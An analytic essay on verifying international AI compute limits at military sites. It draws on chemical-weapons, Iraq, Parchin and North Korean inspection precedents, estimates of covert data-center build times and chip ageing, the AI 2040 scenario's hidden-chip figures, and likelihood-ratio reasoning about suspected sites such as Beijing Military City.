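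After that, the host can dispute the perimeter, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and take samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Once they are inside, managed access lets the host shroud or withhold sensitive items, but it must still let inspectors determine whether it is complying. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It may also offer access to a random selection of buildings instead of all of them.

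Rules that let a site shroud equipment and switch off screens suit a chemical plant because instruments can still detect nerve agent. In an AI data center, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. If the racks were shrouded, inspectors could count them but could not tell what the chips had been doing.

States have rehearsed challenge inspections, but none requested a real one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. So even the strongest treaty text on access to military sites has never been tested against a state determined to refuse. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a power the convention doesn't grant.

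After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had a right to go anywhere in Iraq, but in December 1997 Iraq declared its presidential sites off limits. UN surveyors later mapped eight of these sites, which together had more than 1,000 buildings on about 32 km². In February 1998, Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad that opened them to a special group of inspectors accompanied by senior diplomats.

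The visits began on 26 March and found no forbidden weapons. The inspectors reported that the occupants had extensively cleared out the buildings, and the sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had emptied the buildings because they expected an American attack. The visits could not have shown what the buildings had contained the previous December, though the officials' explanation was plausible at the time and later searches found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons in Iraq. In 2002 the Security Council replaced the arrangement with immediate and unrestricted access. That December, while the United States was openly threatening war, inspectors entered a Baghdad palace after waiting only a few minutes.

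Getting access to Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran, took much longer. IAEA inspectors had visited other buildings there twice in 2005. In early 2012 they asked to see another building. According to information the agency had received, it had once held a large steel chamber for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. Iran refused, saying that the site was military and that the two sides first had to agree on procedures. Over the following months, satellite images showed demolition, earth-moving and running water around the building.

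The head of the IAEA finally entered the building in September 2015 and found it empty and recently renovated. Iranian staff took the samples, and the agency said it had monitored the process. The IAEA's final assessment that December said the evidence didn't support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals. The samples contained only two particles of processed uranium, too few to be conclusive, and the agency wrote that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything there.

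The 100 MW example performs about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ training operations a day, so each delay corresponds to an amount of AI training.

| Procedure | Wait for entry | Operations the example could perform meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Up to 5 days from notice | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | No request in 25 years |
| Iraq's presidential sites | About 14 weeks | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | Emptied buildings |
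| Parchin | About 43 months | $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ | Altered building, two uranium particles |

Even the five-day procedure would give the host time to start a run of $10^{25}$ operations when the notice arrived and finish it before inspectors entered. Removing the hardware would be harder, because the example's 1,000 racks fill about 100 trucks and the host would have to send 20 a day past inspectors watching the gates. The cooling pipes and switchgear for 100 MW would still be there when the team came in. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on hardware much more easily than a limit on what the hardware does.

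### How AI proposals treat military computing

The main AI proposals mostly define what they cover by the amount of computing, regardless of who owns it. Baker and colleagues cover any use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and mention limits on military AI among the rules states might want to check. A cluster at an exempt site would defeat their check on known data centers, even if the search for secret sites went well.

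Scher and Thiergart have the United States and China in mind, and expect governments to play a major role in AI development. In their low-tech approach, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, each chip could report its location by answering timed signals from servers around the world. This may reveal only a general location, so a base could keep its layout private. But the chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

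The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100e and allow challenge inspections. The 100 MW example is more than 4,000 times the monitoring threshold. Both thresholds depend on the amount of computing, so they would apply to military clusters too.

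Harack and colleagues address the problem most directly. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even that work in detail. They still think states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They expect only limited success with AI in weapons, even then. A cluster on a base is therefore easier to verify than the software in a drone, as long as the host lets verification equipment into the hall. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, whereas the United States plans to lease army land for commercial data centers.

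Nuclear arms control gives some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and allowed inspectors close to their secrets. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The comparison is limited because everybody already knew that the two countries had missiles, whereas an intelligence agency may regard even the size of its computers as secret.

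### Choosing a rule for military sites

An agreement could handle military computing in several ways, and it could combine most of them.

| Rule | What it would reveal about the 100 MW example | Main secret at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Location, power, chips and, if the agreement requires it, workloads | What the military is computing |
| Capped military allowance | That the site is over the cap, if somebody can count its chips | The size of the military's smaller clusters |
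| Declared power and chip totals | 100 MW and about 70,000 H100s, but not their purpose | Total military computing capacity |
| Perimeter measurements | 100 MW going in as electricity, or coming out as heat | Daily activity and alert levels on the base |
| Short-notice managed access | Racks, switchgear and cooling for 100 MW | Layout, staff and neighbouring programmes |

Having no exemption is the simplest rule and leaves the fewest gaps. Great powers might refuse to sign, or sign and then pass a law like the American one that lets the president refuse chemical inspections. But they accepted the chemical weapons treaty without a military exemption, which suggests they could agree to the same rule here if it came with managed access. A presidential veto would do less damage if the agreement treated every refusal as a breach.

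A capped allowance would let each state keep some military accelerators outside inspection. To be safe, the cap has to be low enough that the exempt chips can't complete a forbidden run. The largest safe number is

$$N = \frac{C}{p\,u\,T}$$

where $C$ is the agreement's limit on operations, $p$ the peak rate of each chip, $u$ the share of that peak it sustains and $T$ the longest time a run could last. With H100s at 40% of their peak and a year-long run, the allowance is about 80 chips under a limit of $10^{24}$ operations, 800 under $10^{25}$ and 80,000 under $10^{27}$. So the whole 100 MW example would fit inside the allowance of the loosest agreement, but would be nearly 90 times too big for a limit of $10^{25}$. If a run could last five years, each allowance would have to be a fifth as large.

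INFCIRC/153 contains a cap of this kind. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material, but never more than one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with the uranium weighted according to its enrichment. That is about an eighth of the eight kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA assumes a first bomb needs. The same ratio would cut the allowance of 800 chips to 100.

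Armed forces would object that 800 accelerators, let alone 100, is far too few. El Capitan alone is equivalent to more than 40,000. Scher and Thiergart partly answer this objection by proposing to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to everything else, so they can run a finished model but can't efficiently join a large training run. An army could then have many such groups without adding much to its training capacity, though inspectors would have to check the cables. Allies could still pool their allowances, and ten states with 800 chips each could together finish $10^{25}$ operations in about five weeks.

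Paragraph 14's approach would carry over to AI if the host declared how much computing a site has but not what it is used for. The host would report, for example, that a base has 100 MW of computing and 70,000 H100s. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors similarly counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. But a declaration can't prevent a fully declared cluster from breaking a limit of $10^{25}$ operations, which it could do in four days without changing either total.

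A declared power figure would still make remote sensing far more useful, because analysts could check it against their own estimates. Even if estimates based on cooling equipment were off by a factor of two, analysts could easily catch a host that declared 10 MW for a site with 100 MW of cooling, but not one that declared 70 MW. This works only if the host reports each site separately. Paragraph 14 requires only a national total, and analysts could learn almost nothing about any one base from a figure of 500 MW for a whole country's armed forces.

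Inspectors could take measurements at the perimeter without entering the base, either by installing a meter on the supply line outside the fence or by measuring a river's temperature upstream and downstream of the base. At the chip density in the 100 MW example, one megawatt-hour allows about $10^{21}$ training operations, so a limit of $10^{25}$ operations corresponds to roughly 10,000 MWh. If a base with a declared need of 20 MW drew 120 MW, the extra 100 MW would supply that much energy in about four days.

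The meter is less helpful at a base that already has a large lawful load. At 100 MW, an error of 0.5% is 360 MWh a month, which over a year could hide about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the strictest proposed limit. The meter could report only monthly totals to avoid revealing the base's routine, but then inspectors would lose the second-by-second changes in power use that might identify a training run.

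A host could also bypass the meter with its own power plant, but the plant's extra heat would make the site easier to detect with the river thermometers. The legal objection is harder to answer. American law, as published by GovInfo, allows the IAEA to take environmental samples over a wide area only if this won't give it access to information of direct national-security significance. A government could apply the same reasoning to a thermometer in a public river. The agreement would have to state that readings from outside the fence are always lawful, much as the chemical treaty does for its 50-metre strip.

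Short-notice managed access would reveal more than any outside measurement. Even if the host covered every rack, inspectors could clamp a flow meter to the coolant pipes. A 100 kW rack needs about 2.4 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 K, so inspectors could calculate the power from the flow and the temperature rise. Since the number of H100e per megawatt can vary fivefold, the host would also have to uncover a few racks that the inspectors chose, so that they could estimate computing capacity from power.

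Inspecting randomly chosen buildings is a poor way to find a single large cluster. At Iraq's presidential sites, a random selection of 50 buildings would have had only about a 5% chance of including any particular one. Inspectors would need a power line, a warm-water outfall or an informant's tip to work out which hall to request.

Learning what the chips have been doing would require the computer's job records. INFCIRC/153 offers a precedent by letting inspectors examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises without taking copies. A weapons laboratory might accept this arrangement for a summary of its workloads, but probably not for the full records, which could reveal what it was designing. A cheating host could also falsify the summary. Harack and colleagues propose that trusted equipment, rather than people, check the records, but states still have to develop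 and install it.

The host mainly fears that inspectors would be spies. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state reject individual inspectors, and refers repeated rejections to the agency's board. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests another problem, that governments won't request an inspection if the request amounts to a public accusation. An annual quota of inspections would help with both problems. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. Suppose a country has 30 bases with enough power for the example data center, and inspectors may make ten visits a year. Each base could then expect one visit every three years, which is too rare to catch a 14-month run reliably. If meters outside the fences ruled out 25 bases, each of the remaining five could expect two visits a year.

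## Comparing build time with the ageing of chips

A state could keep inspectors off a base and still gain little, because its hardware may be out of date before the site opens. Hardened sites take years to build, while chip makers release better accelerators every year or two and companies keep installing more of them. How far a slow build sets the evader back depends mostly on when it gets its chips and on whether the agreement lets computing elsewhere keep growing.

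### How long construction takes

On open ground, companies build sites far larger than the 100 MW example in a few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The low end is xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW in February 2026. Epoch AI put the site at 946 MW in November 2026, so the actual time seems to be at least 21 months. But large sites can start operating before they are complete. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus to open 18 months before the last.

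Underground, the time depends on whether the cavern already exists.

| Site | Digging | Fitting out |
|---|---|---|
| Ajman, 100 MW, on the surface | None | About 26 months to the first phase (planned) |
| Lefdal, if expanded by 100 MW | Miners had already done it | 2–3 years |
| Gothenburg, 20 MW | Finished in the Second World War | About 27 months (planned) |
| Pickaxe Mountain | About 5 years | Probably since January 2026 |

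Cheyenne Mountain, the American air-defence command post in Colorado, took about five years from the first blasting in 1961 to full operation in 1966. Crews removed roughly 230,000 m³ of granite, somewhat more than the 100 MW example would require for its rooms. Fordow took about four years, according to Iran's dates, and soldiers at the 816 plant dug for eight years without finishing.

A state in a hurry could build faster than most of these projects did. At Behjatabad, about four months passed between the first clearing and the first work on a tunnel. At the 816 soldiers' average pace, digging the example's rooms would take ten months, and digging an access tunnel as large as Lefdal's would take another ten. Fitting out might take 12 months at xAI's projected pace or 27 at Gothenburg's. Together, these stages would take 36 to 51 months. Three years is therefore plausible for a well-run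 project, and six for one that goes as slowly as Pickaxe Mountain. A state that already owns a suitable cavern could finish in one to three years.

### How fast computing grows elsewhere

If a hidden site has a fixed stock of chips while the world's stock grows by a factor $g$ each year, its share after $t$ years is

$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{g^t}$$

where $s_0$ is the share at the start. Published figures support several values of $g$, depending on what one compares the site with.

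Better chips account for part of the growth. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, and has since aimed for a new generation every year. Scher and Thiergart estimated that performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Progress seems slightly slower judging by Microsoft's Narvik campus, whose chips deliver three to four times as much computing per megawatt as H100s, about four years after the H100 came out. That is a factor of roughly 1.4 a year.

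The world's total stock grows faster, because companies also build more data centers. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received about 15 million H100e by late 2025. A year later, the sites in its catalogue had 15.8 million, which it estimated was 45% of the world's capacity. That implies a total of about 35 million, so $g$ was about 2.3. But the catalogue's share could be between 30% and 78%, so $g$ could be anywhere from 1.35 to 3.5.

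The largest single site has grown faster still, from 100,000 H100e in mid-2024 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026.

| Compared with | $g$ | Relative value left after 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt, Narvik against the H100 | 1.4 | 36% | 13% |
| Performance per watt, Scher and Thiergart | 1.6 | 24% | 6% |
| World stock of AI computing | 2.3 | 8% | 0.7% |
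| Largest single site | 2.7 | 5% | 0.3% |

Suppose a state sets aside 70,000 H100s today and then starts building an underground site. The chips are about one part in 500 of the world's stock of AI computing. If that stock grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, they would be one part in 6,100 after a three-year build and one part in 74,000 after a six-year build. To open with the same share, the site would need 850,000 H100e after three years or about 10 million after six. Ten million H100e is more than a quarter of the world's AI computing today.

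A falling share doesn't prevent a violation. The same 70,000 H100s would finish $10^{25}$ operations in four days in 2032, just as they would in 2026. But they would lose the ability to compete with much larger clusters elsewhere. Epoch AI wrote in late 2025 that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e, about 36 times as many as in the example. If an agreement forbids such runs, the evader has much less competition.

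### Buying the chips last

A state can dig before it buys its chips, and Epoch AI's cost estimates give it a strong reason to do so. A data center typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of that. A surface site the size of the example would therefore need about $2 billion of hardware, which ages quickly, and $1 billion of buildings, power and cooling, which age slowly.

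Buying last also preserves more of the site's relative value. The power supply is still fixed at 100 MW, but each megawatt supports more computing with newer chips. If performance per watt improves by a factor $e$ each year, the share becomes

$$s(t) = s_0\left(\frac{e}{g}\right)^t$$

With $e$ at 1.6 and $g$ at 2.3, the site keeps 34% of its original share after three years and 11% after six. If it had bought its chips at the start, it would have kept 8% after three years and 0.7% after six.

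An agreement that tracks new chips from the factory would make this much harder. The state would have to use either chips stockpiled before the agreement, which would age while it dug, or newer chips smuggled in afterward. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about ten times what the example needs. But those smugglers were evading American export controls, which China had no interest in enforcing. An agreement that let both governments audit the factories would leave smugglers far fewer chips to divert.

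Replacing the chips later also means more traffic. Bringing in 1,000 new racks, as in the example, would take about 100 truckloads, and removing the old ones would take another 100. If each load independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the site (an invented figure), one complete replacement would carry an 18% risk of discovery, and three, one every two years, would carry a 45% risk. The state could halve the traffic by keeping the old racks in a spare tunnel, or it could replace only the boards inside them. It could also decide that a cluster good enough for one forbidden run doesn't need replacing.

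### If the agreement stops chip production

If the agreement ends chip production instead, $g$ falls to 1, and the 70,000 H100s remain 0.2% of the world's stock whether the cavern takes three years or six to build. If the parties also retire half of their declared chips, the hidden share doubles to 0.4% even if the evader adds no chips.

Some of the hidden chips would fail, and the state could not easily replace them. If 5% broke beyond repair in each year of use, about 60,000 would be left after three years and 51,000 after six. Chips waiting in a warehouse should last longer, so the main drawback of slow construction would be the delay in using them.

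Better algorithms could even make the wait an advantage. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then three years from now 70,000 H100s could do what would take 1.9 million today. Progress would probably slow under a freeze, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. But any progress would make an old hidden cluster more dangerous over time, and lawful clusters could not grow to offset it. A freeze therefore needs a more thorough search for existing chips than an agreement that lets the lawful stock grow does.

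### The covert project in AI 2040

*AI 2040* is the most detailed published plan that chooses growth. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released it on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from about 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains that the two governments would take joint control of chip factories, trace existing chips and move them into licensed data centers that each side could audit. He reports that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. He says a military project using the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors.

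In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, however, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden share is 0.25%, a sixth of Alexander's figure. The scenario's supplement on covert projects largely reconciles the two figures. It gives an 80% interval of 0.1 to 1.4% for the share that a competent Chinese effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

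| Hidden share | H100e, out of 200 million | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 million | Alexander's account, close to the top of the interval |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | Median estimate, before allowing for detection |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | The branch of the scenario |

The 1.5% is therefore best read as a near-worst case and the 500,000 as a fairly ordinary one.

Both are forecasts for a well-run programme in the late 2020s, and today's figures are worse. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, or 5% of the 20.2 million they considered. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 4% of the world's stock in late 2025, though many of them may sit in ordinary data centers that a declaration would cover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more confident. He says in 80,000 Hours' *AI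 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, and that much of the verification technology doesn't exist yet. His first objection matters more here, because a state that understates its initial stock has hidden those chips before tracking begins.

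The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. None of the new hardened sites described above went from first digging to operation within a year, so the chips would have to go into an existing cavern or wait in storage. At a growth factor of 2.3, they would lose four-fifths of their relative value in two years of waiting. The scenario puts one such project under a hydroelectric dam, which would have power, cooling water and an innocent reason for large underground works. Running 500,000 H100e would take about 700 MW with H100s, seven times as much as in the example, or around 200 MW with chips as efficient as those at Narvik.

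### Why the project would need a decade

The "decade" is how long the AI Futures Project expects it to take to do the research that would lead to a decisive military advantage. A project with 500,000 H100e could break any of the proposed limits much sooner. At 40% of their peak, the chips would perform about $6.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations a year, enough to pass the loosest proposed cap, $10^{27}$, in two months and to repeat a run the size of Grok 3's in just over three weeks.

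The reasoning is that AI progress depends heavily on computing, and a covert project would have perhaps a thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. Its share would keep shrinking as lawful computing grew. But this comparison makes the plan look slightly better than it is, because the owners of lawful chips have to stay under a capability ceiling, while the covert project could use all its chips for forbidden research.

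Another drawback of growth in lawful computing is that, if the deal collapsed, everyone would resume the race with far more computing than before. To address this, Kokotajlo proposes that each side be able to destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal.

How long the covert research takes is very sensitive to algorithms. Suppose the work needs $W$ operations with today's methods, the site performs $C$ a year, and better methods multiply the value of each operation by $a$ every year. The time needed is

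$$T = \frac{1}{\ln a}\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{W \ln a}{C}\right)$$

With the 500,000 H100e above, a project would take 159 years to perform a hypothetical target of $10^{30}$ operations if algorithms did not improve. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the work would take about ten years. At a factor of 3 a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, it would take 4.7 years. At that rate, shrinking the hidden stock delays the project surprisingly little. With only the example's 70,000 H100s, a seventh as many, it would take 6.5 years.

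So the claim of a decade or more holds only if the agreement also slows algorithmic progress or keeps new algorithms from reaching the hidden site. The spread of algorithms is harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count, because a single engineer can memorize an algorithm and take it to another site.

### The dispute over algorithms

In a reply to the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant data centers would not be enough. The reader wanted legal restrictions on publishing AI research, similar to those on military radar and nuclear weapons. AI 2040 recommends almost the opposite, that companies fully disclose to the public how they train their models so that outsiders can spot dangerous work.

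The project answered that its plan does include serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader defended the plan, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which a small group wouldn't have. If that is right, a covert project couldn't make most of the discoveries itself, but it could still copy those that others published. But a third reader pointed out that the plan holds algorithms back while computing grows, so a single breakthrough would have far more hardware to run on.

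Some critics expect the breakthrough to come from imitating the brain. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, the same as the peak of one H100. A method as efficient as the brain would make even the 10 MW site formidable. The project replied that such sudden leaps have been rare, and that people have long tried to build brain-like systems without success. That is reasonable evidence against a leap in any given year, but the plan has to last more than ten years.

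The project estimates about a 10% chance that a covert effort would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It estimates a much higher chance, about 50%, that the deal will openly dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. If the research restrictions worked, they would bring $a$ closer to 1 and give inspectors years longer to find a hidden site. They would be difficult to enforce, because a small research team doesn't need a cavern, power line or cooling towers. Keeping efficient methods secret also wouldn't stop the governments themselves from using them. In the discussion of AI 2040, another participant noted that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and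 each could then run it in secret.

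## Applying the steps to two suspected sites

An analyst who suspects a site usually has several inconclusive clues, such as a spoil heap, a pipe, some guards and a rumour, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify demanding an inspection. The United States faced that decision over a North Korean tunnel complex in 1998, and most of what followed is public. The second case is still unresolved and concerns a military complex near Beijing, where one writer thinks China could hide AI computing.

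### The case against Kumchang-ri

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return, an American-led consortium promised it two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until they were running.

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a second site. According to a summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside. Officials believed North Korea meant to put a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant inside. They thought the project was two to six years from completion. They had no evidence that anyone had poured cement for either building. They based part of their case on other intelligence, which they wouldn't describe.

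NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists some of the separate indications:

- Satellite photographs from 1989 showed pipelines and tunnels.
- The military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was working there.
- The excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor.
- Dams and a pipeline could have been parts of a cooling system.

FAS's *Kumchangni* collects South Korean reports that also described a 3,000-volt wire around an artificial lake, a large guard force and an excavated volume of 400,000 m³. An opposition politician in Seoul said the engineers, the wiring and the dam proved the site was nuclear.

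They proved much less than that. A space of 400,000 m³ could hold a reactor, but it could also hold an arms factory. It is two and a half times the volume of the rooms in the 100 MW example. Carrying 100 MW at 3,000 volts would take about 19,000 amperes, so the wire was probably an electric fence. An ordinary hydroelectric scheme can also have dams, pipes, tunnels and a substation.

Experts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency had cautiously concluded at the time that the digging might have an industrial or military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998). In *North Korea’s Underground Construction*, Quinones drew on his own visits to argue that the country used underground sites for many purposes, and he wanted an inspection before anybody drew conclusions. Accounts of the location also differed, with the first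 reports putting the site north-east of Yongbyon and later ones putting it north-west.

### What access cost

American envoys left the first talks, held in Pyongyang in November 1998, without acceptable terms after 12 hours over two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea wanted $300 million for a visit, and the United States refused to pay.

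The United States and North Korea reached a deal on 16 March 1999, after a fourth round of talks. North Korea would admit an American team in May and allow later visits, and the United States would sponsor a project to help North Korea grow potatoes. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* also mentions press reports of a confidential promise of 500,000 tons of food.

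On 17 May, the day before the inspectors' trip began, the United States announced another 400,000 tons of food aid, which brought the year's total to 600,000. American officials insisted that the aid was humanitarian and separate from the inspection. NTI values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. The United States had given 500,000 tons the year before without any inspection, so the increase was 100,000 tons, worth about $50 million at the same price. Access probably cost between the price of the potato project and $300 million.

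The team first entered the tunnels nine months after the newspaper report. That was long enough for the 100 MW example to perform about $6.6 \times 10^{26}$ training operations, more than the estimate for Grok 3.

### What the inspectors found

The 14-member team visited the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's findings. The inspectors measured and filmed every underground area, crossing the complex several times by routes they chose themselves. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Above ground, they saw an electrical substation and unfinished dams. The State Department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present".

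A second team went in May 2000. It found the tunnels still unfinished and empty, according to the State Department (2000).

Sceptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment before the first visit, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site. The State Department answered that construction had not reached the stage when relevant equipment would be there, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. That seems right, because heavy equipment usually needs foundations, bolts and cables, and removing all trace of them from bare rock would be difficult.

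The same answer shows why the empty tunnels were weak evidence on whether North Korea had planned a reactor. If the project was two to six years from completion in August 1998, a future reactor hall would also have been empty nine months later, so bare rock was about equally likely either way. North Korea could also have planned a reactor and dropped the idea when the story broke.

The measurements were better evidence. The American experts found the tunnels unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium. But they added that a space that large could later support such a plant "with substantial modifications".

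Measuring an empty tunnel would reveal even less about a planned AI cluster than about a planned reactor, because a reactor needs a hall of a particular shape, while racks fit into almost any dry room with level floors. The substation would reveal more, because one built for lighting and drills would be far too small to supply 100 MW.

Other claims about the site have appeared since. NTI relays a defector's account that fumes from an underground uranium mill came out at Kumchang-ri. The mill was supposedly 30 km away, which would require an implausibly long duct. The account also reached South Korea only through a translated Chinese report.

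### What a false alarm can break

The suspicions about Kumchang-ri nearly ended the Agreed Framework, which the United States was trying to protect. The day after the story appeared, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service warned that Congress might stop funding the agreement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 August, 1998* (1998). Some members of Congress threatened to block the fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million, but attached conditions and required a review of the whole policy towards North Korea. The review took about eight months, according to Perry's *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea* (1999).

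If Congress had cut off the oil because of these tunnels, North Korea would have had a reason to restart a real reactor that inspectors were watching. Something close to that happened a few years later, when the framework collapsed over a separate suspicion about uranium enrichment. An AI agreement would carry a similar risk, because a government that walked out over a harmless tunnel would no longer be able to monitor the other side's declared data centers.

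The government still had good reason to investigate. An inspection can be justified even when a site probably has no hidden AI computing, provided that the inspection is cheap and nobody treats the request as a finding of wrongdoing.

### Why most flagged sites are innocent

Analysts can combine evidence using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

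$$L = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the suspicion and $E$ is the observation. If $L$ is 10, the observation is ten times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Finding bare rock at Kumchang-ri had an $L$ close to 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a country has 1,000 large underground or closed sites, and five of them hide an undeclared AI cluster. A satellite search flags 80% of the sites with a cluster and 5% of those without one, which comes to four sites with a cluster and about 50 without. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 16, but a flagged site has only about a 7% chance of hiding a cluster.

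The search performs quite well, but innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by 199 to 1. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which software catches 95 of about 100 AI-written essays, but only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If the false-alarm rate in the satellite search fell from 5% to 1%, the chance that a flagged site is guilty would rise to only 29%.

A second, independent check can raise the chance that a site is guilty from 7% to about 45%, if thermal images reveal heat that is ten times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one. Without that check, the inspectors would have to visit 54 sites. At $50 million to $300 million each, the rough range for Kumchang-ri, the visits would cost about $3 billion to $16 billion, which is a good reason to write inspection rights into the agreement beforehand.

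The second ratio can simply multiply the first only if the two observations are independent. Otherwise the combined ratio for observations $A$ and $B$ is

$$L_{AB} = L_A \times \frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not } H)}$$

where the last fraction is what $B$ adds once the analyst already knows $A$. At Kumchang-ri, a hydroelectric scheme would have explained the dams, the pipes and the tunnels all at once. After an analyst had seen the dams, the pipes said little more about whether the site was nuclear.

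Teague and colleagues recommend combining detection methods so that one compensates for the weaknesses of another. This works best when the methods fail for different reasons. For example, cloud blocks both ordinary photographs and thermal images, but it doesn't affect what an engineer can report.

### Beijing Military City

On 30 January 2025 the Financial Times reported on a construction site of about 1,500 acres (6 km²), about 30 km south-west of Beijing. American officials believed that China was building a wartime command centre there, at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Major construction had apparently begun in mid-2024.

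The images showed deep holes that could hold bunkers. According to Taiwan News, Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, saw several possible underground facilities with possible passages between them, but said a full assessment needed more data. Taiwan News also reports that nobody had yet seen a military presence at the site. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that a former intelligence official thought the site would replace the Cold War command centre in the Western Hills. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the details".

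Construction has progressed since then. Al Jazeera (2026) compared images from January and April 2026 and found that crews were finishing concrete frames and adding roofs. There were noticeably fewer cranes by 1 April. Al Jazeera gives the area as 7.4 km².

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data center. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Webster argues that a command center would explain heavy security, that the site has plenty of room to expand, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He also prefers one large campus to scattered sites, because computers that are far apart exchange data more slowly during training.

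But Webster says there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, and calls his review preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that China would try to conceal the evidence of a covert programme, which is true but doesn't support his suggestion. Images that show no sign of such facilities should make their existence at least slightly less likely, since concealment sometimes fails.

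His other arguments show that the site is suitable, not that anyone has put computers in it. The 100 MW example needs 20,000 m² of floor, about a third of 1% of the site, and many other bases have that much room. China also builds large computing hubs openly, under national plans described in the Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the Eastern Data Western Computing Plan*. No agreement currently requires China to declare these hubs, so a guarded building at one of them would be an easier place for a secret project. The starting probability for Beijing Military City should therefore be low, though not zero, since China might want to protect valuable computers from attack.

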